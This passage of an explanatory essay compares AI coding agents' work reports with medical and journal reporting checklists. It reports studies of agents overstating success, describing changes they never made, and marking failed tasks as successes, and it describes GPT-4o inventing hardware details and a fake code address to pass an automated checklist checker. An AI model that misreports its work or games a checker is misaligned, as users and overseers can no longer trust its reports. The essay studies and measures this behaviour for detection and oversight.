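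The comparison should be easier with agents, since the work record contains the commands an agent ran and what they returned. Readers of a trial usually see only the outcomes that the researchers chose to publish and can't tell how many others were measured, which is why the 2015 review considers its own estimate of biased switching too low. Software can also date an agent's plan automatically, which rules out late registration, but it has to keep old versions of the plan, as ClinicalTrials.gov does with trial entries. Goldacre and colleagues relied on that history when researchers had edited their entries after a trial began.

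A model can compare a plan with a log in far less time than it took to check a trial, although a person still has to review the doubtful flags, as Jia and colleagues found. The record on posting trial results also suggests that easy detection is not enough. Anyone can look up which US trials have overdue results, yet many stay overdue because the people responsible face few consequences. A developer has more control over an agent than the FDA has over a company, and can refuse to merge a change until the agent explains each departure from its plan.

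The motives differ too. Researchers want publications and promotion, and companies want sales, but an agent has no career to protect. Any habit of misreporting comes from its training, which the developer can change. Even in medicine, money does not have a simple effect. In the cancer drug trials, outcome switching was less likely with commercial funding than with nonprofit funding. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest that companies may plan their trials better, or may leave more of the unsuccessful ones unpublished.

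Developers can also run an experiment that Kaplan and Irvin could not. They can give the same tasks to copies of one agent, require a fixed plan from a random half, and count how often each group reports a result that the logs contradict. The plan requirement can be the only difference between the two groups, whereas ordinary heart care also changed between the earlier and later trials.

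## How agents' walkthroughs and reports compare with their work

Few teams keep their agents' plans, but public software projects hold many thousands of agents' accounts of finished work. Most accompany pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. A pull request's written description serves as a short code walkthrough and often as a work report too.

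### Descriptions at odds with the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. In 406 of them (1.7%), the description was badly inconsistent with the code.

That figure comes from a formula, which gives each description a score from 0 to 1:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

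$s_s$ measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. $s_f$ measures whether the agent changed the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, and $s_t$ measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A description with a score below 0.61 counts as badly at odds with the change.

A description that gets full marks on two parts and zero on the third scores 0.6 if the third is file types, and 0.7 otherwise. So mentioning a new test when no test file changed can be just enough to flag a description, while completely unsuitable wording alone is not. The formula also does not account for what the description claims about the code's behavior. If the library agent changed the date comparison in the wrong direction, added a useless test and wrote "Fixed the early fee and added a test", the description would pass.

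Two of the researchers checked the formula by reading 600 pull requests. Of the descriptions it flagged, 74.2% were misaligned (its precision), but it caught only 54.8% of all the misaligned ones (its recall). Correcting the 406 flagged pull requests for both gives 406 × 0.742 / 0.548, or about 550, which is 2.4% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the 600 came from every range of scores, which probably gave low-scoring descriptions more weight than they have in the full set and made the recall look better than it is. Gong and colleagues also counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned, which lowers the estimate further.

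Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent had never made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of generic or placeholder text. GitHub's Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and 74% of its misaligned descriptions claimed changes it hadn't made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a change isn't empty and to look for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Some of these descriptions may be plans that the agent posted at the start and never replaced. Reviewers can spot an empty pull request more easily than one false sentence about a working change.

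Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, because maintainers accepted only 8 of its 234 flagged pull requests. For the other four agents together, the acceptance rates calculated from the published figures are 62% and 82%. The association remained significant when Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. Poor descriptions may make maintainers less willing to accept a pull request, but an agent that loses track of its work may also write bad code and a bad description.

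### Similar wording

Other studies of the same collection have found that agents' descriptions fit their changes about as well as people's do. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used language models to convert each description and code change into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. With one model, the average similarity between description and change was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, where 1 is the maximum. With another, the averages were 0.83 and 0.78.

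Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents did slightly better than people at describing single commits (0.72 against 0.68) and slightly worse at summarizing whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). The pull request score compares the summary with the commit messages, not with the code, so an agent that makes the same false claim in both gets a higher score.

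High similarity doesn't show that a description is true. "Fees now start on the due date" and "Fees now start after the due date" are nearly identical as text, but only one describes a correct fix. When Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model instead of their formula, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags in the hand-checked sample were right. Ogenrwot and Businge studied only merged pull requests, which leaves out most of the badly described ones.

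A description's layout is also a poor guide to whether it matches the work. According to *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), Copilot writes long descriptions with frequent code blocks that highlight the important changes, yet it had the highest rate of mismatches in Gong and colleagues' study.

### What explanations do for a reviewer

Even an accurate walkthrough may not help a reviewer find faults. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 programmers judged assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets a required condition and raises an error if it doesn't. For the library, one might check that the fee for a book returned on its due date is zero. Each programmer saw ten assertions, some correct and some not.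 Some came with a plain English explanation, which could be exact, wrong, too strict or incomplete.

The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. One incorrect assertion, about the elements that two lists share, would reject a correct result if one list contained a repeated element. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error.

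Explanations did not improve results overall. Exact explanations added about 20 seconds to the time a programmer took, without significantly improving accuracy. Explanations that omitted a condition did some harm. Programmers who read them judged 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% for those who read no explanation. That difference could be due to chance, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact explanations, and confidence was significantly higher than with none (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). Omissions were also the second most common fault in Gong and colleagues' sample, so reviewers are likely to encounter incomplete explanations in practice.

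The experiment used short explanations of single lines, many of them from GPT-3.5, so better explanations of whole changes might help more. A study summarized in *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025) tested a tool that attaches brief explanations to newly generated code. Programmers who used it answered 90.2% of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65.0% for those who used a chatbot in their editor. Both groups could get explanations, so the study doesn't show how programmers would do without them. It also tested whether programmers understood what the code does, which is easier than noticing that it does the wrong thing.

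*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who had built a program with a coding agent understood it better when the code had fewer lines and comments, though shorter programs may simply be easier to understand.

Reviewers say they are careful with agents' work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for people's. Over half (55.2%) said reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written pull request, compared with 28.5% for a person's. But the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study also had to reason for themselves, and they accepted about half of the faulty assertions. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labeling a code change as AI-written had no clear effect on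 whether they accepted it.

### How often work reports contain unfaithful claims

A pull request shows what an agent changed, but usually not which commands it ran or what they returned. To check a claim such as "All 43 tests pass", researchers need the session log. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects these logs from developers who install a recording tool and publish their sessions alongside their code. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% of them with Anthropic's Claude Code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote virtually all the code that the developer kept, so the developer may have known little about it beyond what the agent reported.

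For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions. They took one work report from each session where they could and had 435 after removing unsuitable ones. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and log, and another verified the judgments. They did not judge a claim unfaithful solely because there was no test.

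Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower than the share of reports containing one. Yang and colleagues don't state it, but the figures they give for their detector imply that 484 of 2,356 claims were unfaithful, or about a fifth. Reports averaged almost six claims each, so if the unfaithful claims had been spread at random, roughly three-quarters of reports would have contained at least one. Fewer than half did, partly because some reports are longer than others. A reviewer who finds one unfaithful claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of the report.

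The sample may not represent other users. Developers who publish their sessions are early adopters working on public projects, and abandoned sessions may leave no log. Yang and colleagues' total also includes reports with unresolved claims, so 37.24% could be an underestimate even for this group.

### A database fix that created no tables

One of Yang and colleagues' cases began when a user reported that a program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a setup routine that was supposed to create the tables when the program started. It then wrote, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." (The indexers are the parts of the program that had been failing.)

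The user restarted the server, got the same errors, and objected. The agent then looked at the setup routine again and found the cause. The routine handled its database commands in chunks and discarded every chunk because each one began with a comment, so it ran without creating any tables.

The agent had made the change it described, so comparing its description with the code would probably have found nothing wrong. It wrongly treated the presence of the calls as proof that the tables would exist. Restarting the server or listing the tables before writing the report would have exposed the fault.

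### Mostly overstated success

To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They started from 1,221 instances of inaccurate reporting that Tang, Chen and colleagues identified in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), and could classify 339 claims.

| Category | Claims | Example |
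|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one component for silent audio without isolating it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the server was running an older version |

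Some claims belong to more than one category. In 110 of the claims that overstated success, the agent wrongly presented the work as complete or correct throughout. In another 71, it promised behavior under conditions that the code didn't handle. In the remaining 56, which include the database case, it treated a real but limited result as proof of something broader. One agent tested a plug-in's startup using a stand-in for the real program. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

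Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken or when, and another 21 misreported the outcome of a check, so invented test runs like the one in the library example seem unusual. More often, the log contains a real test that doesn't support the claim, so a reviewer has to consider what the test covered as well as whether the agent ran it.

The way Yang and colleagues found these cases may exaggerate the difference. Users soon notice when a feature fails, but if the code happens to work, they may never learn that an agent skipped a test. Invented tests could therefore be more common than the admitted cases suggest.

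### Why 1.7% and 37.24% can both be right

Gong and colleagues used a formula to judge how well each description fit the code as a whole, and 1.7% fit badly. In Yang and colleagues' study, people who read the logs found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of reports. A report with nine accurate claims and one unfaithful one would count toward the second figure but rarely toward the first.

The two studies also cover different kinds of claims. The code can show whether an agent added a test, but work reports often include claims the code usually can't confirm, such as whether the agent ran the test, whether the new version is live or what caused the original fault. The agents differ too, because the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, while the SWE-chat sessions are from 2026. Comparing the percentages therefore can't show whether agents have become less accurate.

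### What follows a challenge

Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases in which a user challenged a claim. On average, dealing with the problem took 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. These times include the agent's responses and commands, but not the time the user spent reading and thinking.

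The inaccurate report accounts for only some of this effort. In the database case, the agent would have had to repair the setup routine even if it had said from the start that it hadn't tested the fix. But an honest report would have spared the user a failed restart and the work of finding the problem.

In these cases, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Without the first challenges, the figure was still 30.71%. Broken software probably caused some of this dissatisfaction, since the comparison sessions were not matched for how well the work was going.

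### Finding unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the log that precedes it. Their four categories guide the checks. The detector picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the log and gives a verdict with the evidence for it. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

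| Method | Precision | Recall | Unfaithful claims found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 421 of 484 | 42 |
| Simple question | 78.75% | 59.71% | 289 of 484 | 78 |

The counts in the last two columns follow from the published rates. Even with the log, a good model missed two-fifths of unfaithful claims when given only a general question. In one report, the agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the difference, but a check using only the general question did not.

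FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't confirmed the file existed. The researchers accepted the claim, since successful installations normally create that file. The true rate of false alarms may be higher than the table suggests, because the test counted only alarms about claims the researchers had already labeled. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share some errors.

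### A growing share of fewer problems

Tang and colleagues studied a larger set of 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat. They used a language model to find problems that users had objected to, and kept the 16,118 problems with enough evidence in the conversation. Of these, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. In one session, a user asked an agent to verify that a task was finished and working. The agent replied that all ten items were complete, but the user then hit a database error caused by a missing column.

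Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of problems per user message fell, while inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of those problems. Its share could have grown even if it became less frequent. For example, if problems fell from 10 to 6 per hundred messages and the share due to inaccurate reporting rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per hundred messages.

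Part of the rise may also come from terminal sessions becoming more common in the later months. Inaccurate reporting made up 26.66% of problems when people used agents in a terminal and 20.36% in a code editor, so more terminal use would raise the combined share even if nothing changed within either setting. The share rose slightly within each setting, but neither rise was statistically significant.

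Counting complaints also misses any inaccurate claim that the user believed. Tang and colleagues' figures imply about 3,640 cases of inaccurate reporting, so fewer than one session in five could have had one. Yang and colleagues took one report from each session and found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of them. The samples differ, but a gap that wide suggests that many unfaithful claims go unchallenged.

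### False claims of success

Simulated tasks avoid this dependence on users because a program can check whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customer-service requests. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. A failure counted as a false success if the agent's last message announced a completed action, such as a refund that wasn't in the database.

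Agents presented about 45% of their failures as successes in airline tasks and just under half in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also operate the system and see whether a fix had worked. This may have discouraged false claims, but the telecom tasks differed in other ways too. Across all three areas, agents presented failures as successes in 616 runs, about 6% of the total. The share of failures presented this way ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

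Advani also used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, where agents record either "success" or "fail" in a status field. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a usable status. The models were older, such as GPT-4o. The figure excludes two of the four agent designs because agents built on them recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result.

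### Does training reward the claim of success?

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favor correct code and announcements of completion because accurate reporting is harder to measure. They call this only "one explanation" for the growing share of inaccurate reports. Yang and colleagues also treat it as a hypothesis to test in training experiments.

Advani's tests of AI judges suggest that training could reward agents for falsely claiming success. Five models read the customer-service runs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. When comparing a false claim of success with an honest admission of failure, they rated the false claim as more complete in 70% to 82% of pairs, although both agents had failed. A developer who used these judges in training would usually reward the false claim more. The judges had this preference even when they could see what the agent's tools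 had returned, so giving a judge the log isn't enough if the judge relies on the agent's confident closing message. But most of these judges are well behind current models, and nobody trained an agent on their scores.

OpenAI trained Codex to admit failure, which shows that rewards can change how agents report their work. But this doesn't establish why agents misreport their work in the first place, and none of the studies of pull requests or sessions observed how developers had trained their agents.

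Some unfaithful claims may be honest mistakes. The agent in the database case apparently had no sign that its fix had failed until the user restarted the server, and an agent that expects its fix to work may report that it works, regardless of what its training rewarded. Training could still be partly responsible if it rewarded finishing quickly more than checking the work. Agents may also be imitating people, since language models first learn from human writing, in which a message that says "fixes the login bug" usually accompanies a real fix.

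If misreports were simple errors, agents should sometimes report failure when their work had succeeded. Yang and colleagues' categories don't include understatement, but their cases began with users' complaints, and few users complain when work turns out better than reported. Counting understated claims in the 435 sampled reports would be a fairer test. If overstated claims far outnumbered understated ones, that would suggest a bias, though it could come from imitation as easily as from reward. A developer could separate the two by comparing the same model's reports on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning.

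The software around a model can also produce false reports without any change in training. In AppWorld, the same model families recorded some failures honestly under two agent designs and none under the other two. A status field that always reads "success" doesn't show whether the agent did any work.

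## What reporting checklists changed in journals and hospitals

A status field is a one-item checklist. Journals and hospitals have used longer checklists for years, and researchers have tested several by comparing people who had to fill them in with people who did not.

The best-known checklist for journals is CONSORT, which is for reports of randomized trials. It dates from 1996, and the current version has 30 items (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025). Under item 18, researchers report how they kept each patient's allocation secret until the patient had joined the trial, because otherwise a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo may hold back someone who is very ill. Item 24a covers how staff actually delivered the treatment and whether patients kept to it. Item 10 covers any important changes after the trial began and the reasons for them,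 so an honest answer would reveal outcome switching. Authors usually submit the completed checklist with their paper and note beside each item where the paper addresses it.

CONSORT covers what researchers report, not how they run a trial. Hopewell and colleagues encourage authors to acknowledge anything they didn't do, and warn against using the checklist to judge a trial's quality.

Suppose the staff of a trial kept the allocations in envelopes so thin that a doctor could read them against a lamp. The checklist might prompt the researchers to admit this in their paper, which would improve the report but not the trial. If they had read item 18 while planning, they might have used a central telephone service instead, and the trial itself would have been better. An author might also complete the form without improving either the report or the trial, by writing "page 6" beside item 18 when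 the only relevant word on page 6 is "randomized".

### Endorsing a checklist and requiring one

Many journals endorse CONSORT, but endorsement can mean anything from publishing an editorial in its favor to requiring authors to submit the completed checklist. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials to compare endorsing and non-endorsing journals on 27 measures of complete reporting. Trials in endorsing journals did better on 25 of them, although only five differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level. The largest of the five was that trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe adequately how they kept upcoming treatment assignments secret. They did not describe the treatments themselves any better.

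None of the 50 evaluations was a randomized experiment, so the journals that endorsed CONSORT may simply have had stricter editors. Turner and colleagues also couldn't find out whether journals checked the forms. Three of the five researchers lead the CONSORT group. A separate review of nine reporting guidelines, cited in *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, found the evidence on endorsement inconclusive.

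Journals' endorsement of CONSORT has not made trial reports complete. *Poor reporting quality of randomized controlled trials comparing treatments of COVID-19* examined 127 reports from the first year of publications. On average they met 52.4% of CONSORT's items, and the worst met 8.6%. Only four adequately described how the researchers carried out the randomization.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of a requirement by itself, using ARRIVE, a checklist for reports of animal research. The researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts at the journal *PLOS ONE* either to the usual process or to one that required authors to complete the checklist and give the page where they had covered each item. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment. Trained assessors, who did not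 know which group a paper came from, then scored the 672 accepted papers.

No paper in either group met the whole checklist. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant subitems when authors had to complete the checklist and 36.8% when they did not. Reporting improved significantly on only one of the 38 subitems, which covers the animals' living conditions, such as lighting, temperature and food. In the checklist group, 74.1% of papers reported these, compared with 52.1% in the other group.

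The requirement may have had a slight effect elsewhere, since the checklist group did at least marginally better on 29 of the 38 subitems. Hair and colleagues designed the experiment to detect large gains, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so it could have missed smaller ones. Requiring the checklist also increased the median time manuscripts spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 301 came with the completed form the journal had asked for. But nobody compared the forms with the manuscripts, and the journal sent a paper on to the next stage even if its authors had ignored two requests for the form. Papers with completed forms typically met about two-fifths of the requirements.

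Reporting of living conditions may have improved because authors usually know these details and can add them in a sentence. But by the time they submit a paper, it is too late to introduce blinding, which means keeping the person who assesses the animals from knowing which ones received the treatment. Authors could still admit that they hadn't used blinding, but few did, and about 19% of papers in each group reported on it.

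### A checklist that brought out admissions

The Nature journals did better with a similar form. From May 2013, they required researchers to complete a checklist when revising life-science manuscripts. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change with papers on similar subjects in other journals. For animal experiments, it checked whether papers reported on four safeguards: randomization, blinding, calculating the number of animals in advance, and stating which animals were excluded from the analysis.

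Before the change, none of 203 papers in the Nature journals covered all four safeguards, while 31 of 189 (16.4%) did afterward. In the other journals, 1 of 164 papers did so before the change and 1 of 189 afterward. In the *PLOS ONE* experiment, 3 of 332 papers with the checklist covered the same four safeguards, compared with 5 of 340 without it.

A paper could meet the requirement on blinding by stating that the assessors were not blinded. The same rule applied to randomization and sample size, and most papers that met these requirements did so by stating that the researchers had not taken the precaution.

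| Safeguard | Reported as done, before | Reported as done, after | Other statement after, usually that it was not done | Met the requirement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization, with method | 2% | 11% | 57% | 68% |
| Blinding | 4% | 23% | 40% | 63% |
| Sample-size calculation | 2% | 15% | 49% | 64% |

In the earlier model of a skipped test, this rule gives authors the same credit for admitting they skipped the work as for doing it. They then have little reason to lie on the form, but the form also gives them no reason to blind their next experiment. The admissions are still useful, because readers who know that nobody was blinded can treat a surprising result with more caution.

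The share of papers reporting that researchers had taken each precaution also rose. Better research is unlikely to explain all of this, because authors received the form during revision, when most of the experiments were presumably finished. Some had probably taken precautions that they would not otherwise have mentioned. According to the study, experimental design improved much less than reporting did.

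This study had a weaker design than the *PLOS ONE* experiment, because nobody assigned papers to journals at random and reporting was already improving gradually. But the other journals' papers barely changed, so a general trend probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The Nature journals had put considerable effort into the checklist and into getting authors to complete it, and they asked for it when authors had good reason to satisfy the editor. Either the effort or the timing could explain why their checklist worked better than the one at *PLOS ONE*.

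Even so, about five in six papers did not cover all four safeguards. The researchers had no access to the completed forms, so they couldn't tell whether authors had left answers blank or editors had accepted wrong ones.

### Checking the form against the paper

Some journals publish the completed checklists, so outsiders can compare them with the papers. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) picked 12 trials at random from three such journals for *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*. Six of the trials needed a specialized version of CONSORT, for example because they assigned whole groups of patients to a treatment instead of individuals, but all six used the ordinary one. Of the other six, only one had a checklist that fully matched the paper on the six items examined.

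In one mismatch, the authors claimed to have explained how they kept allocations secret. They wrote that someone had made a card for each possible order of the test conditions and that "a card was picked blindly for each participant". A reader can't tell whether the person enrolling participants could have known the next allocation. The authors may have believed they had answered the question. Blanco and colleagues suggest that some authors misunderstand the items, and that a completed form may falsely reassure editors. Twelve papers are too few to estimate how common such mismatches are, but they show that inaccurate forms can pass peer review uncorrected.

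In a later experiment, a specialist did check the forms. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, randomly assigned 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* to ordinary peer review or to peer review plus a check by a researcher who knew CONSORT well. All 24 came with a completed form. The researcher used the form to find the relevant passages, checked them against eight important items, and wrote to the authors about what was missing. In one request, the researcher asked for the exact method used to generate the random sequence and gave an example of a good answer.

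After revision, the checked manuscripts adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, compared with 5.68 for the others. After adjusting for how complete the manuscripts were at the start, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). The experiment was small, and the journal rejected six of the manuscripts before revision, so the researchers had to estimate those manuscripts' final scores. The check took an average of 87 minutes per paper.

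A cheaper approach is to remind the peer reviewers. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomized experiments in which journals emailed reviewers a list of ten important items and asked them to check each one. In 243 reports of trial results, authors adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they did not. In 178 trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. These reviewers had to check the items on top of reviewing the whole paper, whereas the specialist at *BMJ Open* had no other job and sent authors precise requests.

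Giving authors the guidance earlier has not clearly helped either. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave one group templates with the reporting items built in, which they could use throughout the writing, and gave the other group only advice on which guideline to use. The experiment found no reliable evidence that the templates made reports more complete.

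Stricter rules can also fail if nobody enforces them. The publisher of the *Journal of Neurophysiology* twice updated its instructions to authors after an audit found poor statistical reporting. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* then examined 580 papers from 2019 and 2020. Several practices had not improved or had become worse since the earlier audit, and 40% of the papers did not define the threshold for their statistical tests.

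### An AI model as the checker

If the main obstacle is the 87 minutes of the specialist's time, a language model is an obvious substitute for the specialist. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried one in 2024. Its authors complete a checklist of 15 questions, such as whether the paper reports error bars and whether it describes the computing resources needed to repeat the experiments. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer.

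The conference gives authors mixed guidance about answering honestly. It promises that reviewers will not penalize them for being open about a paper's limitations, but it also warns that answering "no" when asked whether the abstract matches the results "will not be perceived well by the reviewers".

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant that authors could use before submitting to a conference. The assistant received the paper with each checklist answer and its justification, commented on the answer, and marked it as acceptable or in need of improvement. The conference's reviewers never saw the results. Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant, some more than once.

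About 70% of the authors who completed a survey afterward found the assistant useful, and the same share planned to make changes. Only 63 people took part, so they may not be typical. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate comments and 14 said the assistant was too strict. It had told every author to improve between 8 and 13 of the 15 answers, which is unlikely to have helped them identify the serious faults.

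Many of the planned changes were to the checklist itself. Of 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned better justifications, while 6 mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing. Goldberg and colleagues also compared the two checklists in 40 cases where authors submitted the same paper twice. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. The assistant's verdict improved for 13% of the rewritten justifications and 7% of the unchanged answers, so the extra text made little difference. Some of these authors may also have improved their papers, but a longer justification isn't evidence of that.

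Goldberg and colleagues then tested what might happen if a conference used the assistant to enforce its checklist. They gave another model, GPT-4o, three attempts to rewrite each justification in response to the assistant's comments, without changing the paper. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

Some of the new justifications were false. In one, GPT-4o described computer hardware that the paper never mentioned. In another, it made up a web address for the paper's code. The assistant gave these answers full marks. It had the text of the paper, so it could have noticed that the hardware was missing, but it did not open links, so it had no way to discover that the address was fake. A current model would probably catch more details that are missing from the paper, but it would still need a tool for opening links to catch a fake address.

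Confident claims swayed the judges of customer-service agents in much the same way. The NeurIPS test also shows how quickly a format can become a target for optimization, since the attacking model needed only the checker's comments and three tries, without any training.

### The surgical checklist

Surgical teams use their best-known checklist, the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, as they work. They go through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check whether the patient has had any necessary antibiotics, and count the instruments and sponges. If someone has forgotten the antibiotics, the team can still give them.

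*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were collecting data on their work.

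Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, and found that deaths and complications hardly changed.

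The study with the strongest design was done in Norway. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order and used the departments still waiting for it as a comparison. Complications fell sharply. Deaths also fell, but that difference could be due to chance.

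| Study | Deaths without the checklist | Deaths with it | Complications without it | Complications with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Norway (Haugen and colleagues) | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

The studies counted complications differently, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Ontario's death rate was already less than half that of the eight hospitals, which left fewer deaths to prevent. The 95% confidence interval for the change in Ontario's odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

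Supporters of the checklist replied that many Ontario teams had probably not used it properly. The surgeon Lucian Leape argued this in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), adding that teams need time and training to make such a change. Two American programs fit this explanation. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) studied a program at veterans' hospitals that trained surgical teams and included checklist-guided briefings. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% at 74 hospitals with the training and by 7% at 34 without it. In South Carolina, the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist program, while it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that finish a voluntary program may be better run in other ways, so this comparison probably overstates the checklist's effect.

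The reply also has a weakness, because anyone can explain away a failed checklist by saying that people didn't really use it. Testing that explanation requires watching teams at work. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and colleagues, 2012) reports observations of 142 operations at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the pre-incision part of the checklist in every operation, but the observers found that no team had carried out every item. If records elsewhere are this unreliable, Ontario's high reported compliance is poor evidence that its surgical teams changed what they did.

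### Which features went with real change

The evidence most clearly supports giving someone the job of checking completed forms. *PLOS ONE* and *BMJ Open* both collected the forms, but reporting clearly improved only in the experiment where a specialist compared the form with the manuscript and told the authors what was missing. That experiment was small, but the failure of the reminder emails supports the same conclusion, because people were asked to check without being given time to do it. A developer can give this job to a model at little cost, provided that the model verifies each answer instead of accepting it as evidence.

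None of these studies directly tested whether a checklist item should require a fact or a tick. The argument for requiring facts is that a false statement is easier to expose than a false tick, which is also the reason for citing a line of the log in the library report. But someone still has to check the statement, as GPT-4o's invented hardware shows.

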